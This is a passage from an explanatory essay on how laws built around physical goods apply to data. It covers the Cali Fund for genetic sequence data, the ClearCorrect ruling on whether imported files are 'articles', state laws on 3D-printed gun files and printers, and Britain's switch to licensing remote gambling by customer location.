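The Cali Fund opened that month. By October 20, 2026, it had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firm Prozomix had paid $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085 and the British firm TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had pledged another $3,571. The enzyme company's $40,000 would have made the fund more than six times as large. The UN had hoped for between $1 billion and $10 billion a year (Sherrington and Healy, *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature Fund*, 2026). At 0.1%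 of revenue, raising even $1 billion would require contributions from companies with combined revenue of $1 trillion.

### What happened in Yerevan

The members had planned to set final thresholds and rates at their seventeenth conference, COP17, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Countries approved all the major negotiating texts there, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision on sequence data, another document titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, mostly postponed the difficult decisions. It kept the two rates as indicative and sent a study of rates and company sizes to a later meeting. A new working group would develop the mechanism further and report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. The draft also invited views on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means, two years after the members had made that phrase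 part of the test for who should pay.

One provision let the fund's steering committee start issuing annual certificates, on a transitional basis, to companies that pay. Another let it distribute money before 2028, but only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected by the start of the conference.

The conference also discussed which revenue a company's contribution should be based on. In the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation* (2026), a letter to ministers, the president asked whether companies should calculate it on total revenue or could choose to count only products that use sequence data. If such products bring in $8 million of the enzyme company's $80 million in sales, its contribution at the revenue rate would fall from $80,000 to $8,000. That seems fairer to a firm that makes little use of the data, but somebody would have to establish which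 products relied on it, which brings back part of the tracing problem the members had tried to avoid. The draft also referred this question to the working group.

### Tracing, voluntary payment and double charging

Researchers had good reasons to keep sequence data out of the rules for samples. Biologists learn what a gene does by comparing it with thousands of others, and one search can draw on organisms from dozens of countries. If every country could demand consent, few researchers would complete such a search. Dividing the proceeds would also be hard, because an engineered enzyme may borrow a little from each of many sequences. Amber Scholz and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2022 for separating access from payment, so that the data stay open and the money comes from another source. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centers, lobbied against parts of the Cali proposals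 that it thought would undermine its work. Halewood, Lopez Noriega and colleagues report in *The 16th Conference of the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2025) that the final decision left those parts out.

The members largely gave the researchers what they wanted. The mechanism does not trace sequences, and public databases, universities and public research institutes are not expected to pay. Databases should tell users about the fund and ask depositors for the country of origin where they know it, which adds some paperwork. Provider countries lose more, because a country whose bacterium leads to a best-selling drug has no special claim on the proceeds. The Yerevan draft would divide the half of any early payout meant for developing countries mainly by a biodiversity index, with smaller parts split equally or weighted toward poorer countries.

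Provider countries and their allies object that a voluntary fund gives them almost nothing in return for data that everyone else can use freely. An Lambrechts of Greenpeace International told Sherrington and Healy that "voluntary contributions are simply not delivering." Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told The Straits Times that a firm may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't.

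Defenders of the mechanism can reply that the conference cannot tax anyone, and that members can still make payment compulsory at home. Landry also thinks the small sum collected so far is not enough to judge the mechanism. But the countries where the large drug and biotechnology firms are based could do the most, and they have little reason to burden their own companies first. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law encouraging contributions to the fund, or was even discussing one. On this evidence the provider countries are right about the money, but it is much less clear whether holding out for a binding agreement would have got them one.

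Companies worry about paying twice. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA) asked for a guarantee that a contribution would replace any payment for sequence data under national or international law. It also called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and wanted companies to choose their own. The decision partly protects companies from double payment. A company that pays at the set rate receives a certificate for that year and is not expected to pay more within the mechanism. The decision also invites governments with their own rules to align them so that companies are not charged twice for the same benefits.

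But the Convention on Biological Diversity also made the whole mechanism "without prejudice" to national law, so a certificate cannot cancel a debt under Brazil's statute. If the enzyme company sold $8 million a year of a product covered by that law, it could owe Brazil $80,000 at the full rate and still be expected to contribute to the Cali Fund. Industry's reading of the text is therefore correct, though double payment has so far been a small risk in practice. Governments could remove the risk by recognizing the certificates in their own laws, and the Yerevan draft included a question to them about what that would take. This would not satisfy a country that expects more money from its own law than from its share of the fund.

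### Pathogens and their sequences

The same dispute is more urgent for viruses. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days from a sequence that Chinese scientists published in January 2020, without needing a sample. A 2011 World Health Organization (WHO) agreement on sharing pandemic influenza viruses defined biological materials as physical things such as specimens, virus isolates and extracted genetic material. Manufacturers signed benefit-sharing contracts when they received those materials, so a manufacturer that worked from a sequence alone could argue that it did not have to sign one.

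The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, includes a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system that covers both biological material from pathogens with pandemic potential and the sequence information needed to develop health products. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, at least half of that as a donation. They would commit to this through binding contracts, which the Cali Fund does not have.

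Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex that supplies the details. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September 2026 negotiators were still working on the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential" and on the role of laboratories and sequence databases. Databases are the harder part because some allow anonymous downloads, so WHO cannot know whom to approach for a contract. A laboratory that ships a virus knows who receives it and can require a signature first. Requiring users to register would solve the problem, but it would make work somewhat harder for scientists who need the data quickly in an outbreak. WHO's secretariat was to draft a paper on which sequence databases it might recognize. The annex missed its first deadline, in May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize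 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026) reports that in November member states said they would finish it in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

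## Imported "articles" that arrive as files

A laboratory that ships a virus has to put it in a parcel, which a government can stop. American trade law also depends on the government's ability to stop parcels. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 forbids unfair acts in the importation of "articles" into the United States, and most cases under it concern goods that infringe a US patent or a similar right. In 2015 a US appeals court had to decide whether a file that arrives over the internet is an article.

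### Stopping goods at the port

The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, enforces Section 337. A company that files a patent or copyright complaint must prove that someone imported an article or sold it for import, that the article infringes the patent or copyright, and that an American industry exists around the protected product. The section also covers articles made abroad by a process patented in the United States. If the company wins, the Commission can issue an exclusion order, and customs officers then turn the goods away. It can also issue a cease and desist order, which forbids a particular firm to import or sell them. The orders become final after 60 days unless the US Trade Representative disapproves them, according to USITC (2026).

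These orders apply only to the future, so a patent owner who wants money for past sales has to sue in court. Companies go to the Commission partly for speed. Fues and Garg (2026), in *AI and Section 337 Investigations*, say a typical case takes no more than 16 months. The Commission can also act against foreign manufacturers that American courts cannot reach. Lidgett (2026), in *ITC Opens More Infringement Probes Into New IP Matters*, cites a count of 46 investigations opened in 2025.

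### Teeth that went to Pakistan and back

Patients straighten their teeth by wearing a series of plastic aligners, each shaped for a slightly different arrangement of the teeth. Align Technology held patents on ways of planning and making such a series. Its rival ClearCorrect scanned a physical model of the patient's teeth in the United States and sent the scan to an affiliate in Pakistan. Staff there moved each tooth on the screen to its final position, worked out the positions in between, one for each aligner, and sent the digital models back. In the United States, ClearCorrect then 3D-printed a physical model from each digital one and molded an aligner over it. Only data came in from Pakistan, according to the Federal Circuit's appeal decision in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC* (2015).

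Suppose a patient needed twenty aligners. If the Pakistani staff had printed the twenty models and mailed them, they would undeniably have been sending articles. Instead, they emailed twenty files, and the recipient printed the models.

In April 2014 the Commission found that ClearCorrect had violated Section 337 in two ways, both of which depended on the files being articles. ClearCorrect's American company had used Align's patented methods of forming aligners, but it had done so inside the United States, and Section 337 is a law about imports. The Commission therefore held the Pakistani affiliate responsible for sending in the files that made the infringement possible. The affiliate had also used Align's patented methods of producing the digital models while in Pakistan, so the Commission treated the files as articles made abroad by a patented process.

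### Why the Commission counted the files

The Tariff Act does not define "articles" for Section 337. According to Docket Report's *Digital Data Sets Are “Articles” for Purposes of Section 337 ITC Investigations* (2014), the Commission upheld its administrative law judge's ruling that the files counted as articles. The Commission relied on the 1924 edition of Webster's dictionary, which included the meaning "a thing of a particular class or kind", and on the surrounding words about importation and sale. It concluded that an article is any identifiable item that people trade.

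The Commission also argued from the law's purpose. A 1922 Senate report had described the section's forerunner as broad enough to prevent "every type and form of unfair practice". The Commission also had its own precedent from a 1998 software case, where it had called being able to stop a diskette but not the same program sent electronically "anomalous". One commissioner, David Johanson, dissented from the 2014 decision, and the Commission put its order on hold while ClearCorrect appealed.

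### "Material things"

On November 10, 2015, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Commission's Section 337 decisions, reversed by two votes to one. Chief Judge Sharon Prost wrote that "articles" means "material things". Several dictionaries from the period used that phrase, including one that the Commission had cited in a footnote and then set aside. Prost also pointed out that the Commission had misquoted the Senate report, dropping the words "in the importation of goods" from the middle of a sentence without marking the gap. The omission made the section seem to cover unfair trade of every sort.

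Prost then turned to the rest of the statute, which allows the government to seize an article and requires officials to notify "all ports of entry" when someone tries to bring in a forbidden one. Officials cannot seize a transmission or intercept it at a port. When Congress passed the Tariff Act in 1930, excluding goods at the border was the section's only remedy. The act's ninety-five pages of schedules listed only physical goods. A later revision of the schedules recorded that, by established customs practice, electricity and securities were not articles.

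Judge Pauline Newman dissented, saying it was unreasonable to read a law that protects inventions as excluding those that did not exist when it was passed. Another section of the same act provides that "article" includes "any commodity", and Customs had ruled in 1998 that software sent over the internet was imported merchandise. She complained that the majority would let the Commission block a program on a disc but not the same program as a download.

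The Commission and Align asked the full Federal Circuit to rehear *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Com'n*, and it refused on March 31, 2016. Newman dissented again, and no other judge joined her. She reported that she had surveyed forty-five dictionaries published between 1900 and 1930 and found thirty definitions of "article" that could fit Section 337. Only five of them used the word "material" or something similar. Prost and Judge Kathleen O'Malley replied that none of the thirty was inconsistent with "material thing".

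### The dictionary and the port

The dictionary argument is weaker than Prost made it sound. A definition such as "a thing of a particular class or kind" fits a file about as well as it fits a shoe. Five definitions out of thirty do not establish that ordinary speakers used the word only for things they could touch. Lexicographers in the 1920s had little reason to consider whether an article could be a stream of data, so their silence is about as informative as Congress's silence on airplanes in McBoyle's case. The other twenty-five definitions are consistent with "material thing", but this proves little, since most of them are also consistent with the Commission's reading.

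The argument from the remedy doesn't depend on which dictionary definition a judge uses. In 1930, Congress relied on officers at ports to enforce the section and gave them nothing to use against anything that did not pass through a port. The customs practice on electricity also helps, because officials had decided that electricity, which people can sell but cannot hold, was not an article.

But in 1974 Congress authorized cease and desist orders, which bind a firm instead of stopping a shipment. Venable (2015) points out that Align never asked for an exclusion order, so the Commission only ordered ClearCorrect to stop. ClearCorrect had an American company that could obey the order or pay a fine. Prost answered that Congress had added these orders as a softer substitute for exclusion, and that the Senate report on the 1974 act disclaimed any change in the Commission's jurisdiction. The Commission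 may also replace a cease and desist order with an exclusion order, which would be useless against data.

Newman was right that the order would have worked against ClearCorrect. It would not have worked against a foreign company that has no American arm and sells files to dentists who print for themselves. To stop that company, the Commission would have to give orders to its customers or to the internet providers that carry its data. The Commission is most useful against foreign firms that courts cannot reach, because it can have their goods stopped at the border. Reading "articles" to include data would therefore have given it either a second way to pursue companies that a court could already reach, or a power over data traffic that Congress had never discussed giving it under Section 337. That seems the best reason for the court's result, and it does not depend on how Webster's defines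 "articles."

### Film studios and open-internet groups

Most of the organizations that filed briefs had no stake in dental products. The Motion Picture Association of America, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Association of American Publishers cared about files because foreign pirate sites send films, songs and books as data, and all three supported a rehearing. National Law Review's *ITC’s Authority to Bar Infringing Imports is Limited to Tangible Articles* notes that some people in the technology and entertainment industries wanted the Commission to become a place to fight online piracy. According to Newman, those concerned with copyright warned that the ruling removed a remedy just as their products were moving to digital form.

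The Internet Association, a trade body for internet companies, also filed a brief, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, which campaign for an open internet. Those on this side feared an agency with power over data in general. O'Malley stated that fear most fully in her concurring opinion. She wrote that the Commission had in effect claimed authority over every internet transmission entering the country, though it had never regulated the internet and had no expertise in keeping it open. She would have ruled against the Commission without reading the statute closely, reasoning that Congress does not delegate a question of that size without saying so.

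O'Malley pointed out that Congress had already set a balance for online copyright, with limits on service providers' liability. A Commission order to a provider might have upset that balance. Members of Congress had also introduced a bill, the Online Protection and Enforcement of Digital Trade Act, that would have given the Commission jurisdiction over digital imports, but it did not pass. She wrote that nobody in those debates had suggested that the Commission already had this power.

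Newman answered that blocking infringing goods is not regulating the internet. That fairly describes the order against ClearCorrect, which named one company and one kind of file, but the publishers and studios wanted the ruling for quite different cases.

### What Align could still do

Align lost a fast procedure for enforcing its patents, but the court noted that its decision left other remedies open, including a lawsuit in an ordinary federal court. That was a real option for Align because the Commission had found that ClearCorrect's American company itself infringed by making aligners in the United States. A court that agreed could award damages and order the company to stop, wherever its files came from.

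The patents on producing digital models were harder to enforce. ClearCorrect had used those methods in Pakistan, where a US patent has no force. Patent law bars importing a product made abroad by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit had limited that rule to tangible products. A foreign firm that uses a patented method to produce data and sends only the data to American customers can therefore escape both laws. The gap is narrow. It covers firms that work only with data and have no premises in the country, as one might expect when a law is triggered by something physical.

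A patent owner can also look for a physical import to target. Prost specified that the case was about data sent electronically, not data on a disc or thumb drive, so a drive mailed from Pakistan would presumably still be an article. *Suprema v. ITC*, which the full Federal Circuit decided earlier in 2015, is more useful. Suprema made fingerprint scanners abroad, and an American company, Mentalix, added software to them after they arrived. The scanners infringed a patent only once the software was running. The court still upheld the Commission's action against the imported scanners, because Suprema had induced Mentalix to infringe.

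Fues and Garg apply both decisions to AI. Section 337 probably doesn't cover training data or software that arrives over the internet, but it does cover chips, smart glasses and cars with AI features. They count at least five complaints in 2025 about products built around AI. They also imagine a foreign maker of car camera modules that helps American dealers install lane-keeping software after import. Under *Suprema*, the owner of a patent on the combination could ask the Commission to block the cameras. They advise clients to tie software claims to hardware wherever possible. The Commission may narrow this route, since it has asked parties in a recent case how closely a company must be involved in importing before it is liable.

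### Old words after Loper Bright

Congress has not changed the word "articles" since the ruling, though members continue to introduce bills about Section 337. In September 2026, Representatives David Schweikert and Don Beyer introduced one that would tighten the test for a domestic industry, require the Commission to weigh the public interest before excluding products, and make complainants disclose who is funding their cases. None of the changes listed in the announcement from Schweikert's office, *Schweikert, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Refocus ITC* (2026), would alter "articles". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the think tank ITIF wants exclusion orders against "goods and services" from companies in countries such as China. An exclusion order against a service would face the same problem at the port.

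The law on agency interpretation has moved against the Commission. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if Congress had not clearly settled a question, judges accepted any reasonable answer from the agency, even if another seemed better. Prost held that Congress had settled the meaning of "articles", and that the Commission's answer was unreasonable anyway. Newman would have deferred to the Commission. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), so an agency's view now counts only so far as it persuades the judge. That decision would also make it harder for CMS to stretch "materials" to cover data.

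Fues and Garg doubt that this reopens ClearCorrect's case. The Commission lost under a test that favored agencies, and *Loper Bright* removes Newman's fallback argument. Her view that the act should be read in light of new technology also fits poorly with the Court's emphasis on what words meant when Congress wrote them.

However, the end of deference does not always narrow a law. *Loper Bright* takes the choice of interpretation away from the agency, whether the agency's reading was broad or narrow. In *Lashify v. ITC* (2025), the Federal Circuit rejected the Commission's reading of the domestic-industry requirement as too strict, which let more companies file complaints.

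An agency is much safer from legal challenge when Congress has told it to write the definition. The Arms Export Control Act authorizes the President to designate which items count as "defense articles", and the State Department's rules under the Act include technical data. The department could regulate blueprints and, later, files for making firearms without stretching the word "article". Prost and O'Malley cited the definition of "defense articles" in 2016 to show that lawmakers can make a law cover information when they want to.

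## Firearm laws and digital gun files

The State Department used its export-law power over technical data against gun files in 2013, after a Texas company put the design of a plastic pistol online. Export law mentioned designs, but the main federal gun statute, the Gun Control Act of 1968, regulates physical objects.

### The weapon and its frame

The Act defines a firearm as a weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition also covers silencers and destructive devices. It includes "the frame or receiver" of a weapon, the part that houses the firing mechanism, even when sold alone.

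Businesses that import, make or deal in firearms need a federal license, and many of them must keep sales records and run background checks on private buyers. Makers and importers must also mark each gun's frame or receiver with a serial number. As the Supreme Court explained in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the checks keep guns from criminals, and the serial numbers and records let police trace a gun to its maker and buyer. Both depend on a physical object passing through a business that can engrave it and check the buyer.

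A company that only publishes a design file does not make or sell weapons, so the Act does not require it to get a license, and it has no frame to engrave with a serial number. Someone who downloads the file and makes one gun for personal use generally needs no federal license either, because that person is not in the business of making or selling guns. The gun then has no serial number, and there is no sales record or background check, even though no one has violated the Act.

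When Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, it chose to license businesses and leave hobbyists alone. Exempting hobbyists made little difference then. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act, has said that equipment, materials and designs were too expensive at the time for people to make reliable guns at home. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that police sent about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities for tracing in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The federal report behind those figures does not specify how many of the guns came from 3D printers, so the figures don't show how much of the growth is due to digital gun files.

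### Gun files as arms exports

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a single-shot pistol called the Liberator. The State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether they were technical data, which under the arms-export rules includes information needed to make a weapon. The department treated posting a file online as an export, which needed a license, because foreigners could download it.

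That theory avoided any argument over the word "firearm", but it was a poor fit for the domestic problem. Emailing the same file to a customer in Ohio would not have been an export. The company also had to keep the file from Americans to keep it from foreigners.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015. A trial judge, and then a divided federal appeals court in 2016, refused to suspend the department's demand while the case went on. Neither court decided whether the files were protected speech. In 2018 the government settled, agreeing to let the company publish the files, to change its own rules and to pay nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. A group of states sued at once, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the permission to publish and later set it aside, finding that the department had not properly explained why it had changed its position.

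In 2020 the government moved most ordinary firearms from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce generally does not regulate published information, but it made an exception for gun files posted online in a form ready for a machine to make a firearm, frame or receiver. Those files still need a license. The exception separates information that a person reads from instructions that a machine carries out, and it does not cover a design that someone must first prepare for the machine. States also challenged the transfer, and in 2021 an appeals court held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing it.

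### New Jersey names the file

New Jersey regulated digital gun files directly. In July 2018 its attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing them for use by the state's residents, relying on general laws against nuisance and negligence. The company took the files off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in the state who is not licensed or registered there as a gun manufacturer. The statute covers design files and other code, stored as a digital model, that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a firearm or a component. It applies to distribution "by any means, including the Internet", so it covers downloads as well as files delivered on a drive. The Federal Circuit treated the two differently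 for imports.

The company began publishing online again in 2020, but it now screens visitors and turns away anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms license. The statute has therefore changed the company's conduct, although the courts have not settled whether it is constitutional.

### The file as speech and the file as a tool

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech without a strong reason, and programmers exchange ideas in code. Two professors established much of the law on whether code counts as speech by challenging export rules on encryption software. In *Bernstein* (1999), an appeals court found that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to state ideas exactly and check one another's work. The court later withdrew that opinion, but in *Junger* (2000) another court held more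 broadly that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

Defense Distributed can also argue that its files do nothing by themselves. Its complaint called them "mere information stores", which a person must choose to use. A printed book of gun designs would be speech, and on this view the same designs remain protected even when a computer can read them.

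The reply to the argument that gun files are speech is that people want them for making guns. In *Corley* (2001), a court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that programmers could communicate through the code, but found that the ban targeted the code's ability to instruct a computer, which was not speech. A gun file is like the numbers for cutting a key, because a buyer can get the key without understanding the numbers or learning anything from them.

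In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and some neighboring states, considered both arguments in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote for the court that code can be speech but isn't always. She reasoned that musicians express something whenever they play a score, while code can make a thing happen without anyone expressing anything. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to teach it that way. She also cited rulings that treat aeronautical charts as products, more like a compass than a book.

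Under Krause's test, anyone who claims First Amendment protection for code must show that the restricted use of it communicates ideas. A court looks at the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code, what it is for and what, if anything, it conveys. Krause also quoted Frederick Schauer on the difference between acts that a right covers, which a court must examine with that right in mind, and acts that it ultimately protects. In *Corley*, the First Amendment covered the code, but the court upheld the ban. New Jersey could likewise win even if gun files are speech.

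### What the Third Circuit left open

The court upheld the dismissal of the case because the complaint contained too few facts, and did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company had listed many kinds of file without saying which ones the statute restricted, how people used them or what they expressed. Some, such as text notes about federal gun laws, were plainly outside the statute. The trial judge had invited the company to add the missing facts, and it had declined.

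The court rejected the claim that the words "may be used" are too vague. It said that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, which juries routinely settle. It dismissed the Second Amendment claim because nobody had alleged that the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

Each side described the ruling in its own favor. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* reported that the Constitution does not prevent states from restricting these files. The Second Amendment Foundation, which sued alongside the company, attributed the dismissal largely to technicalities in *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026). The foundation's account is more accurate about the files themselves, since a better complaint might have survived, but the court did reject its broadest argument, that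 all code is speech.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. The docket for *No. 26-184* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond, then filed a response on November 25 after the Court asked for one. As of early December, the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

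### Kits, frames and an IKEA table

In 2022, ATF took a different approach and kept its focus on physical objects. Companies were selling kits of parts that a buyer could turn into a working gun at home, and some of them claimed that a kit was not yet a firearm. ATF issued a rule stating that the Act covers kits that someone can readily complete, as well as partly finished frames and receivers. Makers and sellers of these products would need to get licenses, add serial numbers and run background checks.

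In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion relied on ordinary speech, as Holmes's had in McBoyle's case, but this time ordinary speech supported the government's position. Gorsuch wrote that people often use the name of a finished thing for an unfinished one, as when an author calls a manuscript a novel or a friend who has just been to IKEA calls a box of boards a table. Congress had also defined "weapon" to include a starter gun, which fires blanks until someone converts it. A tester completed one kit in the record in 21 minutes, which was less work than Congress had already accepted for converting starter guns.

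The kit makers' best argument was that Congress had written "combination of parts" into the definitions of silencers and destructive devices but not into the definition of a weapon. Gorsuch answered that the omission made the definition of a weapon narrower than the others but did not exclude every kit. He also cited ATF's decades-long practice of treating some unfinished frames as firearms. Even after *Loper Bright*, a consistent practice like this can be evidence of what a law means. The Trade Commission had no comparable record of stopping files at the border.

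The decision has limits. The challengers had argued that the Act could never reach a kit or an unfinished frame, so the government could win with only some clear examples of ones it covers. Gorsuch conceded that at some point a collection of parts is too far from a gun to be called one, just as a few lines are not a novel. The rule excludes a raw casting not yet recognizable as a gun part. A digital file is even further from being a gun, because it contains no parts.

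ATF could extend the old definition to kits without a free-speech dispute, because the kit makers challenged only the agency's authority and its reading of a few words. New Jersey's statute closed a gap that ATF could not, and it was drafted carefully enough to survive a vagueness challenge. But because the statute regulates files, it raised a free-speech dispute that the licensing of gun dealers never had, and clearer wording cannot fully remove it. A law against publishing model weights would face a similar dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that technology companies now have a better chance of First Amendment protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find it.

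### Duties on the printer

The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C* (2026), a budget bill that became law on May 27, regulates both digital gun files and the machines that use them. Knowingly giving "digital firearm manufacturing code" to another person is now a misdemeanor unless the recipient holds both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license. A sender who reasonably believes that the recipient will not misuse the code has a defense. The law also adds the code to its list of gun-industry products, so a company that sells only files can owe the same duty as a gun maker to prevent unlawful use.

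Under the text, possessing the files is a crime only if the person intends to make an illegal weapon or to pass the code to certain people who may not have it. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, had warned that possession alone could bring criminal penalties. The intent requirement should help the state in court because it ties the offense to a plan rather than to a file's content. But *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* points out that the Supreme Court's ruling on kits did not address whether instructions are more like speech or more like a gun part.

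New York's printer rule forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has technology that checks every file and refuses to print guns or illegal parts. The rule largely avoids the dispute over speech because it does not restrict publishing or reading designs. It also ties the law to a physical thing again, at the point where data becomes an object.

However, a rule that uses printers as a proxy for guns covers much more than gun-making. Its definition of a printer includes any machine that builds or cuts a three-dimensional object from a digital design. A dental laboratory that wanted a printer for making aligners would have to buy one with blocking technology, while a licensed gunsmith could ask the attorney general for permission to buy one without it. The rule also does not cover printers that New Yorkers already own.

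Stevenson (2026) argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that software cannot reliably recognize gun parts, because many have the same shape as harmless ones. A hand drill, for example, looks somewhat like a pistol. New York's legislature allowed for the possibility that the technology might not work. A working group must first recommend standards, and if it finds the technology infeasible, the state need not write any rules until that changes. If officials use all the time the law gives them, the duty on sellers will start in about May 2029.

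California's version is weaker. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) include a summer 2026 draft that would have banned the sale of printers without blocking technology from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 26 has neither the fixed date nor the crime. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether the standards body ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. If a standard exists and shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to write its own requirements, and the ban on selling printers without the technology begins a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by July 1, 2029, the department may stop checking.

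## Online gambling and the location of the equipment

A 3D printer has to be close to the person who wants the gun, so New York can at least regulate the printers that shops sell there. The computer that runs an online roulette game can be anywhere. Britain's Gambling Act 2005 nevertheless based its licence requirement on where that computer was, and soon most British online gambling was with operators who kept their computers abroad. In 2014 Parliament changed the law to base the requirement on where the customer was.

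### A server in Manchester

The 2005 Act set up the Gambling Commission as regulator and made it an offence to provide gambling without a licence or an exemption. It covered casinos and betting shops as well as "remote" gambling by internet, telephone, television or radio. A remote operator needed a licence only if at least one piece of its gambling equipment was in Great Britain. Equipment meant the machines that store a customer's bets, present a virtual game, or determine or store a result, according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Draft Gambling (Licensing & Advertising) Bill* (2012).

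Under the 2005 Act, a firm with a server in Manchester would have needed a British licence even if it took bets only from Canadians. A firm with all its equipment in Gibraltar would not have needed one, even if it took bets only from people in Manchester. For a law meant to protect British gamblers, this rule was both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

Ministers had chosen this rule. In 2001, an official review under Sir Alan Budd had recommended that a new regulator license all remote gambling. The government agreed, but decided to treat gambling as taking place wherever the operator was based, an approach called *place of supply*. It hoped that British firms would get similar freedom abroad and that British standards would spread. Operators from Gibraltar or the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbours) could advertise to British customers under their home licences, as could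 those from four places on a "white list": Antigua and Barbuda, the Isle of Man, Alderney and Tasmania. Gibraltar's regulator, rather than Britain's, therefore oversaw bets that British customers placed with a Gibraltar bookmaker.

### Four-fifths of the market goes offshore

Clive Efford, an opposition spokesman, told the House of Commons in November 2013 that all but one of the major online betting companies had moved offshore to avoid tax. In the same debate, the minister Helen Grant gave the Gambling Commission's estimate that about 85% of remote gambling by British consumers was with operators it did not regulate (Parallel Parliament, 2013). The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Pre-legislative scrutiny of the draft Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Bill* (2013) put the share at around 80%. Although 207 operators held remote licences from the Commission in March 2012, they had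 only a small part of the market.

When an offshore site refused to pay winnings or ignored a gambler's request to be barred from the site, the Commission could not investigate and had to refer the customer to a foreign regulator. Some overseas firms and regulators refused its requests for information, in some cases citing data protection law. One branded homepage could also lead to games licensed by different countries, so customers often could not tell which country's rules applied.

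Still, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Impact Assessment of Regulatory Future of Remote Gambling Consultation* (2010) conceded that no specific public protection issues had yet arisen. The government based its case for change on risk and on unfairness to British-licensed firms, which paid for regulation and for research into problem gambling while their offshore competitors did not have to.

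### From "capable of being used" to "used"

Officials considered agreements with foreign regulators, but doubted that every regulator would accept a single standard that was not backed by statute. They also considered requiring a licence only from firms that advertised in Britain, but this would have missed any firm that could find customers without advertising. They decided to require a licence from every operator that dealt with British customers, an approach called *place of consumption*.

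The first draft of the bill was too broad, covering any remote gambling service "capable of being used" in Great Britain, even if nobody there used it. A Brazilian bingo site in Portuguese would have needed a British licence unless it blocked British visitors. The committee asked for clearer wording, and the final Act is narrower. According to the official notes, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014* (2014), an operator with no equipment in Great Britain needs a licence if people use its service there and it knows, or should know, that they are doing so or are likely to. The bingo site probably wouldn't need a licence if one British student found it. A site that shows its prices in pounds and accepts British debit cards would struggle to claim it didn't know about its British customers. An operator that does not want a licence has to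 take steps to keep British customers out.

Parliament added this test to the old one instead of replacing it, so the firm with the Manchester server and the Canadian customers still needs a licence. It also abolished the white list. For advertising, it kept the draft's wider phrase, so nobody may advertise an unlicensed service that British customers would be able to use.

Parliament had to change the tax rules separately. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-591/15* (2017), the old rules charged operators established in the UK duty on their profits from customers worldwide, while those established elsewhere paid none. The Finance Act 2014 instead charged 15% on gambling with a "UK person", wherever the operator was based, according to Out-Law's *Legal challenge against remote gambling tax in the UK falters*. At 15%, a firm with £10 million in profits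 from British customers and £10 million from foreign ones would have owed £3 million under the old rules if it stayed in London and nothing if it moved to Gibraltar. Under the new rule it owes £1.5 million in either place, so moving no longer reduces its British duty.

### Gibraltar goes to court

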